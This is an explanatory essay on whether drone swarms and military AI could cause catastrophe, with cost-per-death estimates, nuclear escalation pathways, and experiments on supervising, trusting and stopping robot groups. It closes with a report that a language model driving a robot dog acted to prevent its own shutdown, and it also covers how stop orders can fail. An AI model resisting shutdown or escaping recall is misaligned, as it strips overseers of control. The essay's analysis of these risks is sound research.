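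Giving every step the same probability hides which steps people disagree about. A reader of the evidence so far might choose 95 percent for mass fielding, 90 percent for delegation, 50 percent for serious divergence, 10 percent for failure to stop it, and 10 percent for persistence or irreversible harm. Multiplied together, these give about 0.4 percent. Being certain of the first two steps would raise the result only to 0.5 percent, while raising the chance of a failure to stop it from 10 to 50 percent would raise the result to about 2 percent. So news of more drones, which causes much of the alarm, changes the estimate less than a good experiment on recalling them would.

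Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give an estimate that is too low or too high, because people tend to judge each step on its own and forget that it depends on the earlier ones. Jamming, for instance, encourages delegation, creates unfamiliar conditions and blocks stop orders. In a war with heavy jamming, the later steps therefore become more likely together, and multiplying separate guesses based on everyday conditions would give too low a figure. Safeguards can also affect more than one step. A hard time limit that works makes a failure to stop the weapons less likely and rules out persistence, so a single design decision could lower two of the five probabilities.

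## Whether unmanned systems could cause a global catastrophe

The five steps describe how people could lose control of unmanned systems, but they do not show how many people could die. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) examines that question. An influential earlier definition of global catastrophe excluded a disaster with 10,000 deaths and included one with 10 million, but did not say where between them the threshold lay. The paper therefore sets its own threshold of at least one million deaths, across at least several regions of the world, within minutes to several years.

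The geographical condition excludes even a swarm attack that killed a million people in a single city, though such an attack would be among the worst events in history.

Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach the threshold for a global catastrophe on their own in the near term, and that military AI is more dangerous where it interacts with nuclear weapons. Their main reasons for the first conclusion are that other weapons probably kill more cheaply, that states that want to kill on that scale already have the means, and that industry would struggle to supply enough suitable drones, though this last argument has weakened the most since they made it.

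### The price of a million deaths

Much of this debate goes back to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. In the film, tiny drones recognize people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, replied the following month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed but listed four assumptions behind the film, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that governments cannot keep the drones from terrorists, that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks, and that nobody has an effective defence. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

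Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, put a price on such an attack. In the version that Maas and colleagues report, each drone costs $100, half of the drones succeed, and delivery doubles the cost. As a formula:

*C* = *K* × *c* × *d* / *s*

Here *C* is the total cost, *K* the number of people killed, *c* the price of a drone, *d* the multiplier for delivery and *s* the share of drones that kill somebody. For 100,000 deaths, this gives 100,000 × $100 × 2 / 0.5, or $40 million. Maas and colleagues write "casualties", which can include the injured, so counting them all as deaths may overstate how many people the drones would kill.

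Ten times as many deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, if nothing else changed. The $100 price is also low, since *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, a forum essay, puts the explosive-carrying drones of recent wars at $500 each. The table shows how the cost of a million deaths depends on the assumptions. The bottom two rows use harsher figures, chosen only for illustration.

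| Price per drone | Share that kill | Delivery multiplier | Drones needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 2 | 2 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 50% | 2 | 2 million | $2 billion |
| $500 | 10% | 2 | 10 million | $10 billion |
| $500 | 1% | 10 | 100 million | $500 billion |

A large state could afford any of the first three rows. The price of a drone matters much less than the success rate and the cost of delivery. Both depend on range, payload, transport and defence, and the estimates for them are close to guesses.

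Range is a severe limit. Turchin's 2018 analysis, *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, gives small, cheap drones about ten minutes of battery life and a range of one or two kilometres. In a dense city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, about 126,000 people live within two kilometres of any launch point. To kill a million, attackers would have to kill everyone around eight such points, or one person in ten around eighty, and the points would have to lie in several regions of the world. Turchin thinks small fuel engines could eventually give drones a range of 1,000 kilometres, but such drones would be heavier and more expensive than those in Aguirre's calculation.

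A bigger payload would let one drone kill many people, but Maas and colleagues argue that the supply of munitions, rather than the supply of drones, would then limit the attack. They also doubt that insect-sized drones, which some writers imagine in clouds of billions, are big enough to do much more than reconnaissance.

Turchin estimates that a dangerous drone would weigh around 100 grams, so two million of them would weigh 200 tonnes, a modest cargo. It would be harder to bring them within a kilometre or two of their victims in many places at once before anybody raises the alarm. Maas and colleagues think a terrorist group would struggle to prepare an attack of that size undetected. A state could hide more, but it would have to hide its preparations inside other states.

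Simply multiplying Aguirre's result by ten would ignore defence. After the first hour, people would go indoors, police would look for launch sites and soldiers would shoot at anything flying, so the second 100,000 deaths would be harder to cause than the first. Turchin, who is more pessimistic about defence than Scharre, thinks high-quality protection is possible only for small groups and short periods, and that ordinary people cannot live in their basements for more than a few days. But a drone with a ten-minute battery cannot wait for days unless it can land and recharge.

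Maas and colleagues compare Aguirre's $40 million with the price of existing weapons of mass destruction. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. If one B61 killed 100,000 people, it would cost $49 per death, excluding the aircraft, compared with $400 for the drones. They also cite a 1969 UN study that estimated the cost of causing civilian casualties over a square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear, $600 with chemical and $1 with biological weapons. They consider these figures badly out of date.

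They judge that swarms are probably less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". But a country that cannot obtain fissile material may still be able to buy motors and cameras, and $400 million is less than the price of one modern destroyer.

### Drone production since 2020

Maas and colleagues thought the small military market showed how hard it would be to obtain enough drones for attacks on a catastrophic scale within a decade or so. In 2019 Janes, a defence information company, expected the world to buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. Maas and colleagues conceded that catastrophic attacks could become feasible if all the civilian factories switched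 to making weapons. They also noted that in 2020 the US Navy was discussing tactics against swarms of up to a million drones.

The war in Ukraine has made those figures outdated. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters that Ukraine and Russia were each producing about four million drones a year, and that China could probably produce more than twice that number. The US Army was acquiring only about 50,000 a year and aimed to buy at least a million within two to three years.

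These round numbers come from one official, Driscoll, who was arguing for buying more drones, and they count scouts together with attack drones. But even if the figure for Ukraine were four times too high, Ukraine alone would be making about twelve times as many drones in a year as Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten. At the rate Driscoll gave, either side could build the two million drones in Aguirre's scaled-up attack in about six months. The case from production therefore no longer holds as an argument about numbers.

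The same war also suggests that Aguirre's 50 percent success rate is high for any population that has had time to prepare. If the two countries build about eight million drones a year, and the war kills far fewer than a million people a year, then far fewer than one drone in eight kills anybody, even if drones caused every death. Drones are still dangerous, and *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to them. But many of the drones only observe, and others attack vehicles or buildings. The soldiers they target are also alert, scattered and protected by jammers and nets, unlike people in a shopping street.

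Four million drones also don't make a swarm if each still needs its own pilot. In *A Plague on the Horizon*, Kallenborn (2024) expects drones that coordinate among themselves to spread unevenly. Some states may race to build massive armed swarms, while others may never manage sophisticated ones. This limits the risk, but less than a shortage of factories would, because an army can change the software of drones it already owns.

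The near-term conclusion of Maas and colleagues now depends only on range, delivery, defence and the willingness of states to build such a force. They allowed for this by writing that their conclusion held unless political, economic or technological conditions changed.

### Estimates of the upper limit

Turchin asks whether drone swarms could kill nearly everyone, a harder question than the one Maas and colleagues ask, and gives four conditions under which swarms could become a global catastrophic risk. General AI would have to arrive late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing. Drones would have to cost less than $1 each. Defences would have to lag behind attack. The world's armed forces would have to adopt a posture favouring swarms as a strategic weapon able to kill civilians.

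Turchin derives the price condition by rounding the world's population up to 10 billion and assuming that each drone kills one person and that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon. That allows $10 per drone if every drone succeeds, and less if many fail. At $500 each, the drones would cost $5 trillion. Price is therefore a strong barrier to extinction but a weak one to killing a million people, which would take one ten-thousandth as many drones.

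Turchin expected the price to fall quickly. A standard estimate of economies of scale implied that a thousandfold rise in output would cut the cost to about a seventh, and Turchin thought that tens of billions of small military drones might be possible in the 2020s. This estimate relied partly on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, which was probably more than ten times too high, judging by the figure of five million for 2020 in the chapter by Maas and colleagues. By late 2025 the leading producers were making millions of drones a year. The condition about general AI also looks less likely to hold than it did in 2018, because AI has advanced so fast, though this does little to make the world safer.

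Turchin considers extinction by robotic armies alone "possible, but unlikely", with a probability of about 1 percent. Turchin does not derive that number, so it is best read as "small but not negligible". Turchin thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with other causes, such as a world war in which states also used nuclear and biological weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also consider such drones more likely to add to global instability than to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

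Kallenborn (2020) argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass harm because an army can always add more drones or heavier weapons. For example, 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any definition of a weapon of mass destruction. This is true, but it would be equally true of 10,000 crewed bombers. No law of nature limits the harm such a fleet could do, but whether anybody will build one remains an open question.

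In a later article, which Maas and colleagues quote, Kallenborn writes that swarms are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons but could cause as much death and destruction as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Kallenborn's 2020 study puts the deaths at roughly 90,000 to 146,000 in Hiroshima and 39,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki. Killing a million people would therefore take about seven to eleven attacks as deadly as Hiroshima, spread over several regions. Kallenborn also acknowledged that no true swarm appeared to have attacked anyone yet, so nobody could judge from experience how much harm one would do.

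### Deliberate attacks and runaway fleets

Almost all of these estimates concern people who intend to kill. They help to bound the harm that a given number of drones could do, but they do not measure the chance that anybody loses control of the drones, and Aguirre's $40 million figure does not depend on that chance.

An accident is extremely unlikely to kill as many people as a deliberate attack by a fleet of the same size and type, so the estimate for an attack is close to an upper limit for an accident. An attacker chooses crowded places, a moment of surprise and drones suited to killing people. A fleet that misidentifies its targets starts wherever its commanders sent it, possibly with weapons chosen for use against tanks or radars, and among soldiers who are used to shooting drones down.

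Maas and colleagues argue that states have little need of swarms for mass killing because they own nuclear weapons. That would make a government less likely to order such an attack, but it would not prevent a malfunction. The size of a runaway fleet would depend on how many drones its owner had built for ordinary war, and the war in Ukraine shows that this can be millions.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios include accidents. In one, a large autonomous army attacks people because of a mistaken command, and in another, two clouds of drones accidentally start a war with each other. Turchin adds that a standing robotic army lowers the intelligence needed to cause a disaster, because once the machines exist, a program that repeatedly finds and kills people would be enough. However, Turchin's route to extinction requires the combination of a long delay in general AI, an enormous stockpile and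 an accidental order to attack everyone.

### How long the machines could last without people

A drone cannot keep operating indefinitely, as a simple program can, because it needs energy, munitions, repairs and eventually a replacement. People currently supply all four.

Energy is the easiest to automate. Solar cells could recharge a small drone, but would make it slow. Turchin estimates that it would be stationary most of the time, cover perhaps 10 kilometres a day and need several years to cross a continent. It could not cross an ocean, but it could keep moving and searching for new victims for a long time after its army had lost track of it. This is the most plausible form of lasting loss of control in this literature, though it would be slow and local.

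Munitions impose a tighter limit. A drone that explodes can attack only once, and one that carries four missiles must return to someone who can reload it after firing them. Drones are also hard to maintain. Turchin points out that a smartphone can work for years if someone keeps charging it, but drones have moving parts that break, and they must fly in bad weather. Turchin foresees a self-sufficient swarm with its own repair and resupply drones, but such a swarm would still need a stock of parts and ammunition.

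Relying on unmanned systems to run factories would be the deepest form of dependence on them. Turchin expected robots to take over more of the production line and its supply chain, and some factories to build parts of other factories. Google DeepMind announced a new robotics model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This is real progress, although picking and packing parts is still much simpler than making them.

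How far such a robot could replace people depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose that assembling a drone took 50 steps and that a robot had a 96 percent chance of success at each one, independently of the others. It would finish only about 13 percent of the drones without a mistake. If it noticed every failure and could retry each failed step once, the figure would rise to about 92 percent. Noticing and correcting errors therefore matters more than the success rate on the first attempt, and it is much of what human workers in automated plants still do. A runaway fleet would also need mines, power stations, chip factories and explosives works to all keep running for its benefit while people tried to shut them down.

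For now, people could end almost any loss of control by no longer supplying the machines, but this would work slowly against a fleet that is already charged and armed. In the earlier formula for harm, cutting off supplies limits the number of attacks each weapon can make, but it does not prevent attacks using what the weapon already carries. For example, a fleet of two million loaded drones could operate for its first day without any factory supplying it.

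Unmanned systems' dependence on supply is therefore strong evidence against a loss of control that lasts for decades, but weak evidence against one that does terrible harm in hours. Further automation would reduce this dependence in stages. Automatic charging would come long before automatic rearming, and both long before a factory system that could keep running without people.

### The route through nuclear weapons

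Maas and colleagues think that military AI is much more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe by helping to start a nuclear war. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Scientists still argue about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests, but even without it a large nuclear war would exceed the threshold of one million deaths many times over.

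The chapter describes six ways in which AI could make such a war more likely:

1. **Automated decisions.** A state could let software authorize a launch or choose the targets, so that a false alarm might lead straight to an attack.
2. **Pressure on people.** Faster warfare leaves leaders less time to think. Even a mistaken belief about the enemy's AI could hurry them.
3. **Supporting systems.** AI could fail in power grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads, and the failure could spread to nuclear forces.
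4. **False information.** Disinformation could mislead leaders in a crisis, and a third party could use it to set two nuclear powers against each other.
5. **Cyberattacks.** AI could help attackers break into nuclear command systems. An attack on a conventional network could also look like an attack on a nuclear one if the two share equipment.
6. **Threats to the deterrent.** Better surveillance could expose weapons that a country relies on to survive a first strike, which might tempt its enemy to attack, or tempt the country itself to fire early.

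Unmanned systems matter most in the last of these. Cheap naval drones could follow the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and drones sent only to watch an enemy's nuclear forces could look like the first move of an attack. This danger can arise even when the machines are doing exactly what their owners want. A swarm whose operators had lost control of it could have the same effect if it strayed towards a missile base or attacked a warning radar by mistake. It could cause a catastrophe without killing a million people itself, by leading a frightened government to believe that a nuclear strike was coming.

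The first pathway, automating the decision to launch, is the most direct and probably the least popular with governments. Maas and colleagues found that few states showed serious interest in it and that senior American officials had ruled it out. The closest precedent is the Soviet system Perimeter. When switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's arsenal semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators were still involved.

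The case is weakest on probability, because the six pathways are hypothetical and the chapter does not estimate how much any of them raises the chance of war. Some military AI could lower that chance, for example by giving leaders more accurate warning and therefore more time. Researchers have used wargames to study how machines affect a crisis, but no one can check the results against a real nuclear war.

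Yet a nuclear war could kill so many more people than a swarm disaster that even a tiny increase in the chance of war could matter more. Suppose armed drones added one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. That would add 10,000 expected deaths a year. A swarm disaster that kills a million people would need a yearly chance of one in 100 to match that toll.

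Drones have already struck nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with cheap drones smuggled close to them. The drones destroyed a significant fraction of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, according to *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The commentary said that Russia might respond with nuclear threats if it believed the West was involved. No nuclear strike followed, which is mildly reassuring about how much provocation a nuclear power will tolerate. But Ukraine had planned the attack and could explain its purpose. If a government's drones had hit the same bombers by mistake, it would have to convince its enemy within minutes that the attack was unintended.

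## Experiments with people supervising robot groups

How long a malfunctioning fleet keeps causing harm depends largely on how soon its supervisors notice and whether their orders work. Researchers have run many trials on how many robots one person can direct, but far fewer on whether that person could stop them.

They call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. A simple estimate uses two times. The neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably with nobody attending to it, and the interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it:

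fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 5 seconds of attention, its operator can attend to 60 / 5 = 12 others while it works, so the fan-out is 13. A group of 200 robots that each need 5 seconds of attention a minute would need 1,000 seconds in total every minute, or about 17 operators. For one person to run all 200, each robot would have to work alone for 199 × 5 = 995 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

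The estimate assumes that robots need help one at a time. If a software fault or a jammer disrupts all 200 at once and each takes 5 seconds to fix, the last one waits nearly 17 minutes, however well it normally works alone. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, also call a universal fan-out number impractical because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

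A person can get around the limit by supervising robots in groups, because each group they attend to counts as one unit in the formula. For example, thirteen groups of twenty drones contain 260 drones.

### Giving orders to groups

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* compared steering with goal-level commands. In virtual reality, participants used a simulated robot sheepdog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen in 90-second trials. They either steered the dog with a joystick or pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the dog planned its own path around the flock. They performed better with the buttons and reported a lower workload. Everyone tried both methods, in varying order, so differences between people can't explain the result. However, the animals followed simple rules, and nobody was trying to interfere.

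Better steering controls can help too. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steering a simulated swarm finished 19.4 percent sooner when they used body movements than when they used an ordinary transmitter. The trial detected no difference in accuracy or total workload, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a small one.

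The largest field test of goal-level command came from OFFSET, the DARPA program on urban swarms. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one of the two teams that took part and answer yes to the title's question.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and had no direct view of the vehicles. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it in stages. The commander then added "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software usually chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle found its own way. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback selecting a play.

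Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (about 3 percent) reached that level. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

Some periods were worse than the average suggests. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the commander tried to keep as many of the team's 91 real vehicles moving as possible. During those 35 minutes, 16 percent of the scores showed overload. The longest spell of overload came the next day, when very little was moving. The wireless network kept failing, and the commander struggled to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. Breakdowns seem to have burdened the commanders at least as much as the number of vehicles did.

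The figure of 100 robots also needs qualification. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, not all at once, and the team had added 30 simulated vehicles partway through. Two commanders shared the work when the team put its largest fleet of real vehicles, 140 in all, in the launch area.

The other team, from Northrop Grumman, had a single operator supervise 174 vehicles at once with a laptop and a mouse. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a separate commander decided what the swarm should do, an engineer looked after the vehicles' condition, and eight or nine people helped in the field. Navigation errors often kept the ground vehicles out of buildings, so the swarm mostly did surveillance. The paper gives no figures for the operator's workload.

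OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can set a large group to work outdoors with real vehicles, wind and unreliable radio. It can't show how an ordinary soldier would manage, because the operators were experts on their own teams' systems, and Adams and colleagues studied only two people. Their workload score is also least reliable for visual workload, which was probably the heaviest part of the load, because the headset had no eye tracker and they used an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft instead.

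The exercise included a mock enemy, with printed tags representing fighters and bombs. Some tags could disable a vehicle by Bluetooth. But cameras read the tags easily, so the commander rarely had to work out whether the swarm had found a fighter or a bystander. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could raise the workload. The radio failures were also accidental, whereas an enemy would time them to do the most harm.

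### What a supervisor notices

A commander can direct a swarm without knowing what each member is doing. This works well until one of them does something wrong.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well supervisors keep track of drone fleets of different sizes. Six professional drone pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings, which they saw as a miniature scene through a mixed-reality headset, and answered questions about the state of the mission and its safety. They kept a good picture of what was happening with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they increasingly just reacted to alerts. Six pilots are too few to fix the limit precisely. The change in behaviour matters because people who rely on alerts will mostly notice the faults that designers wrote alerts for.

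Sudden changes in a group's size can also make it harder to follow. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms with 4 to 24 drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or twelve drones from one clip to the next, and rose when it shrank by as many. Changes of two or four drones made little difference to accuracy, although people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease, possibly because the strain of the larger swarm had not worn off.

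Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real software could report a missing drone. The trial therefore measured attention rather than performance in an actual job. It is still relevant to fleets that reorganize themselves, because a supervisor would see the same kind of jump when two groups merge in flight.

A faulty drone that stays in the group can do more damage than one that disappears, because the others may act on its reports. The *Australian Army Journal* article *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* argues that errors can compound in a team whose members depend on one another. The article supports this with reasoning rather than an experiment. The danger depends heavily on how the machines combine their information.

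Suppose 100 drones vote once on which of two roads to search, and three of them have broken sensors. Those three can change the result only if the vote is close. Now suppose the drones are locating a target, and each repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates, except for one faulty drone that never changes its own. If messages can pass between all the drones, directly or through others, the 99 working drones' estimates will gradually approach the faulty one, because the averaging stops changing them only when they all match it. Their supervisor would then see all 100 drones agree on the wrong location. Designers can reduce the risk by making drones ignore estimates that are far from the rest, but this works less well if several drones share the same fault.

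Another safeguard is a person who independently checks the robots' reports. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in DARPA's underground robot contest, which allowed one human supervisor per team. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at its first event the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects or locations. Although this was an observation from a contest rather than a controlled trial, it shows that a person can catch errors in the robots' reports. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, so this safeguard weakens as groups get larger.

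### Trusting the machine's advice

A supervisor who sees the right information may still defer to the machine. Researchers call this automation bias. They call the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people trust algorithms too much or too little. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. Participants trusted the algorithm too much if they gave up a correct answer for its wrong one, and too little if they rejected its correct advice and kept a wrong answer.

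People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether participants had read that their adviser was highly competent. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system could be riskier than none, because it might give them confidence before they learn where the system fails.

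Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to over-trust, which gives some reason to expect better of officers. Their training may explain the difference, but so may selection, since West Point chooses its cadets and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The survey took about twelve minutes and earned them a tiny course bonus. Those conditions are very different from those of an officer with a screen full of possible targets and soldiers under fire.

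Making machines more accurate won't necessarily stop people from over-trusting them. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more over-trust errors with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A targeting system that is right 999 times in a thousand gives its operator little practice in catching its errors.

Human intervention can also be a mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

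### Ordering a group to stop

Most trials with robot groups score people on completing a task, such as finding objects or penning animals. These trials provide little evidence about how well people can halt a group that is going wrong.

In the sheepdog experiment, the "stop" button held the dog in place, but animals near the dog could keep moving away. Operators who steer a group through one of its members would have the same problem, because stopping that member doesn't stop the rest.

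OFFSET produced a more serious case by accident. On 17 November 2021, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, the commander launched a mission at 13:31. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began to fall. The vehicles' positions were not reaching the commander's display, and the commander could not issue new tactics until the team fixed this. Attempts to recall that model began at 13:37, six minutes after the launch. In the earlier example of 500 armed drones that each fire every fifteen minutes, a six-minute delay would allow about 200 wrong attacks. The OFFSET drones were unarmed and could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery.

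During other network failures, the display ran half a minute or more behind events. One commander recalled, "We were flying blind." The team knew the positions were out of date but kept assigning tasks. This is understandable in an exercise, but an armed force would need to train its operators out of the habit.

All orders in Northrop Grumman's system passed through one program, so if it failed or lost contact with the vehicles, nobody could command or recall the swarm. The team planned to run copies of the program on the vehicles. That would remove the single point of failure, but it would also let the swarm continue its tasks after losing its headquarters.

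An order that reaches every drone can still come at a bad moment, as happened when the operator of the scattering swarm repeated the command to regroup. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that finding the best moment requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle if the order came now and comparing this with the result of waiting. In practice, an operator's software could estimate the best moment from the time since the last order, how closely the drones are staying together and how accurately they are keeping their direction.

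Waiting is sensible when a group of search drones is drifting apart, but not when an armed swarm is attacking the wrong people. Designers can avoid the need to wait by including a stop order that each drone obeys on its own, such as an order to land immediately. The drones then don't have to coordinate, so the group doesn't need time to settle.

People also need enough time and a useful option. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on moral responsibility, participants watched ten short videos of drone flights. An alarm signalled each critical situation, and the video stopped ten seconds later. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. In the last flight, every action led to a crash. The researchers arranged this to ensure that everyone experienced a bad outcome, so it is not evidence of how often real operators face such a choice. But Longo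 (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that operators can keep formal responsibility after losing any practical means of interrupting the system, and the last flight is a clear example.

It would not be hard to test directly how quickly an operator can stop a large group of vehicles. Researchers could plant a fault in the group without telling the operator when to expect it, jam part of the radio link, and record how long it takes before the operator notices the fault, the stop order goes out and the last vehicle stops. They could repeat this with 10, 50 and 200 vehicles to see whether the delay grows with the size of the group.

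## Experiments with AI models that drive robots or work in groups

The OFFSET swarms used tactics that engineers had written in advance. A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take an instruction in ordinary language and work out the steps itself. This makes a group easier to command, but it also gives the software more opportunity to choose a plan nobody intended. Researchers have tested such models in single robots and in large groups of software agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision. They have tested them much less in groups of robots.

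### Skill at controlling machines

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

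Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The navigation result is more relevant here because most unmanned vehicles need to find their way far more than they need to handle objects.

Progress has also been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an index of robot-control systems in which general language models rank first and second, ahead of any system built specially for robots. On five benchmarks followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least four times in five rose from 25 percent in August 2026 to 43 percent three months later.

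Speed is a bigger obstacle than skill for AI models that drive robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues calculate in *Claude plays robotics* (2026) that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested, which date from before July 2026, could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked. At that rate, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 50 to 100 metres between commands.

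The models did much better when they gave general directions to a separately trained controller that moved the joints. Drones already have autopilots that could serve as this controller. A language model in an unmanned system would therefore most likely choose where vehicles go and what they do there, while faster software flies them.

### One model in command of several drones

Many AI models can now perform basic flights with a real drone. For *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), researchers sent models from five companies a single message telling them to take off, hold position, roll an imaginary die to pick a compass direction, fly one metre that way, land and disarm. Nobody could script the flight in advance because the direction depended on the roll. Each model completed the task on both of two aircraft within four attempts. A sixth model succeeded on one of the aircraft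 at its fifth attempt.

Models fail much more often on harder flights. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash flew a small real drone up to an object in all five attempts and found a hidden object in four out of five, but failed all five attempts to follow a moving one. Across four kinds of task, it succeeded in 45 percent of real flights, compared with 64 percent in simulation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 30 percent of real flights, compared with 46 percent in simulation. Each model made only 20 real flights, but both succeeded about a third less often than in simulation, which is a reason to read the simulated results below with some caution.

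The same model commanded two drones at once to solve a small puzzle. One drone read the number 5 on a sign, the other read 20 and 35, and the model added them up and sent the first drone to a chair marked 60. The researchers had used four drones in simulation but flew only two real ones, because more than two interfered with one another's Wi-Fi.

Larger groups exist only in simulation so far. In *SkySim* (2026), a language model turned commands such as "form a sphere" into a position for each of up to 30 drones. The model got every standard shape right, and a separate controller kept the drones from colliding. Each plan for 30 drones took about 50 seconds, which is fast enough for a light show but too slow for soldiers under attack.

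In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli (2026) addresses the difficulty of keeping a mission going after the first plan. The system gives a language model live readings from the drones and sensors and lets it act only through standard tools, without writing new code in flight. Iannoli still concludes that control by language models has clear limits.

*CommandSwarm* (2026) turns a spoken or written command into a structured program for the swarm and adds a stricter check by rejecting any action that is not on an approved list. Like a limit on time or area, this works even if nobody understands the model's reasons. However, the list does not check whether the target is right, so if "attack vehicle" is on it, an attack on an ambulance will pass.

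### Robots that departed from their task

The best-known story about a drone turning on its operator is hypothetical. It spread widely online in 2023, after an American colonel described a simulation in which an AI drone killed its handler. Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that the US Air Force denied running such a simulation and said the remarks described a "hypothetical thought experiment". The story illustrates the danger of a badly specified objective, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

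Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

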